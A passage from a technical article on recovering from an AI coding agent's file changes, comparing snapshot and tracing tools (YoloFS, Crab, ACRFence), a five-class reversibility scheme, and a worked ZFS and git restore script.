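| `scripts` renamed | restores `scripts`; `tools` may remain | restores the old name | restores the old name |
| Permissions | executable bit only | executable bit only | restores them |
| `uploads` deleted | restores files that Git doesn't ignore | restores the files but not empty directories | restores it |
| Upload | can't undo it | can't undo it | can't undo it |

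YoloFS has the best coverage if the agent started inside it. Only the agent's own commands run in this layer, so a database server that was already running would change its files directly. YoloFS also works only on Linux, and a developer who finds a problem after approving the changes needs a separate backup to reverse them.

### Restoring a file without losing later work

If the developer added a port setting to `config.yml` after the agent ran `sed`, restoring the old file would correct the timeouts but erase the port setting.

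Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem with four small text files in November 2026. They had an agent's edit followed by no later edit, a later edit in another paragraph, or a later edit on the same line, and compared three ways of recovering:

| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged since the agent's edit | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | restores the original | restores the original | restores the original |
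| In another paragraph | erases the later edit | leaves the file alone | removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| On the same line | erases the later edit | leaves the file alone | leaves the file alone |

All four files gave the same result in every case. The later edits always came after the agent had finished, so the tests don't cover two programs changing a file at the same time.

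Similar problems arose outside plain text. In one Git test, a contributor made a commit after the agent's. The usual command for undoing the latest commit then removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's. In SQLite, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so a check that compared only the beginning and end states would have passed.

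Waghmare and Sufi use these results to support a scheme with five classes of action, from R0 (no effect) through R1 (restorable), R2 (compensable) and R3 (hard to recover) to R4 (irreversible). An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. A complete copy of the prior state exists.
2. Whoever is undoing the action has permission to write that state back without anyone else's help.
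3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

If an action is in R1 only because of a copy, the software must confirm the copy before the action runs. Otherwise, the action returns to its stricter class. By this rule, the `sort` command is restorable with a confirmed copy of `emails.csv` and irreversible without one. The upload fails the third condition regardless of what the developer saved, because another server has received the file.

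The scheme is useful for deciding when to pause an agent, but its labels need checking. Sufi reviewed 148 tools with the help of an AI model, and the resulting classes matched the original ones for only 75. The scheme's software only checks that another program has made a copy, and doesn't make copies or restore anything itself.

### Using a trace to decide when to take a snapshot

*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines an eBPF tracer with snapshots. It runs outside the containers or virtual machines where agents work. After each turn (one model reply and the commands that follow from it), an eBPF component checks what changed, and Crab then saves the files, the running processes, both or neither. It does most of this while the agent waits for the model's next reply.

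A snapshot taken after each command preserves the state that the next command will change. A tracer's event for `sort` arrives too late to save the old contents of `emails.csv`, but the snapshot taken after `sed` already contains the full mailing list.

The text of a command would be a poor guide to whether a snapshot is needed. A command such as `python fix.py` might change a thousand files or none. Shell commands made up 60.4% of the tool calls that Wu and colleagues recorded, and only 5.3% of the 12,483 shell commands contained a redirection. Crab observed the effects of commands instead, which let it skip the snapshot for up to 87% of turns.

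Wu and colleagues tested recovery by crashing each task once. On shell-heavy tasks, Crab recovered correctly every time. Restoring only the conversation worked for 8–13% of tasks, and restoring both the conversation and files worked for 28–42%. Restoring files was often not enough because later commands depended on a process that was no longer running. The test measured whether an agent could continue after a crash, which is easier than removing one bad change while keeping later work.

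Skipping snapshots also makes recovery depend on a complete trace. If the tracer misses a write through a memory mapping, for example, it may treat that turn as harmless. A later deletion could then destroy the only copy of the new data.

For one developer, taking a file snapshot before every command is safer and adds little delay. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, ZFS filesystem snapshots took no more than about 22 milliseconds, even after a command that created 1,000 files. Saving running processes was far slower, taking 47 seconds for 64 one-gigabyte processes at once, so it makes more sense to save those selectively.

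### Restoring the session

Suppose `/home/dev/shop` is its own ZFS filesystem, and a hook in the agent's software takes a snapshot before each command. YoloFS uses such hooks in Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI, so the agent programs already support this kind of pause. The snapshots have names such as `before-sed` and `before-sort`. These commands would then reverse the session:

```bash
cd /home/dev/shop
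S=.zfs/snapshot
cp -a $S/before-rm/uploads .
for f in tools/*; do
  chmod --reference="$S/before-chmod/$f" "$f"
done
mv -nT tools scripts
cp -p $S/before-sort/emails.csv emails.csv
git merge-file config.yml \
  $S/before-sort/config.yml $S/before-sed/config.yml
curl -T emails.csv https://lists.example/emails.csv
```

The developer restores the permissions before renaming `tools`, because the `chmod` events and the snapshot both use that name. The `git merge-file` command does a three-way merge, which restores the old timeouts and keeps the new port setting. If the two edits overlap, Git marks the conflict for the developer to resolve.

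The snapshots supply all the old contents, but the developer needs the trace to write this script safely. Comparing snapshots shows that `config.yml` changed but not who changed it. The trace shows that the rename by `sed` came from the agent and the later write came from an editor that the developer started, so the developer knows to merge that file rather than replace it.

If the developer saved the port setting after `sed` finished but before the next snapshot, `before-sort` would contain both edits, and the merge would remove both. The trace would show the editor's write between the agent's rename and the snapshot. Taking a second snapshot as soon as each command ends would make losing the developer's edit less likely, but it couldn't separate edits made while a command was running.

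The trace also shows which changes the snapshots don't cover. If `uploads` is on a separate filesystem, a snapshot of the project would contain only an empty directory in its place. The device number in an earlier event for one of the photos would then differ from the project's. Checking for such differences is better done at the start of a session, when the developer can still add the second filesystem to the snapshots. The snapshots also don't cover changes made to paths outside the project, through connections to other servers, or through requests to local services such as Docker.

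The developer also needs to check for processes the agent left running. If the agent had started a web server after changing `config.yml`, restoring the file wouldn't change the timeouts the server had already loaded. The developer can look for process launches with no matching exit event, then restart or stop them.

### Requests that a snapshot cannot take back

Restoring the files can also lead the agent to send a request twice. If the developer goes back to `before-curl` and lets the agent continue, it may upload the mailing list again. AgentRewind doesn't repeat requests from before the checkpoint, because it takes their results from its log, but everything after the checkpoint is actually executed.

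*ACRFence* (2026) proposes a log that records each irreversible tool call with its arguments, along with information from eBPF monitors about the system at the time. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the new call is equivalent to a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded reply without sending the request again. If it differs, for example because a payment has a new recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the session.

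The mailing list would be a difficult case because the corrected upload uses the same command as the faulty one, although `emails.csv` now contains customers' addresses. A comparison based only on the command could return the old reply and leave the server with an empty list. Logging a hash of the uploaded file would distinguish the two requests. An eBPF tracer can record that `curl` opened the file, but the developer can't tell which version the server received unless the log also identifies the contents.
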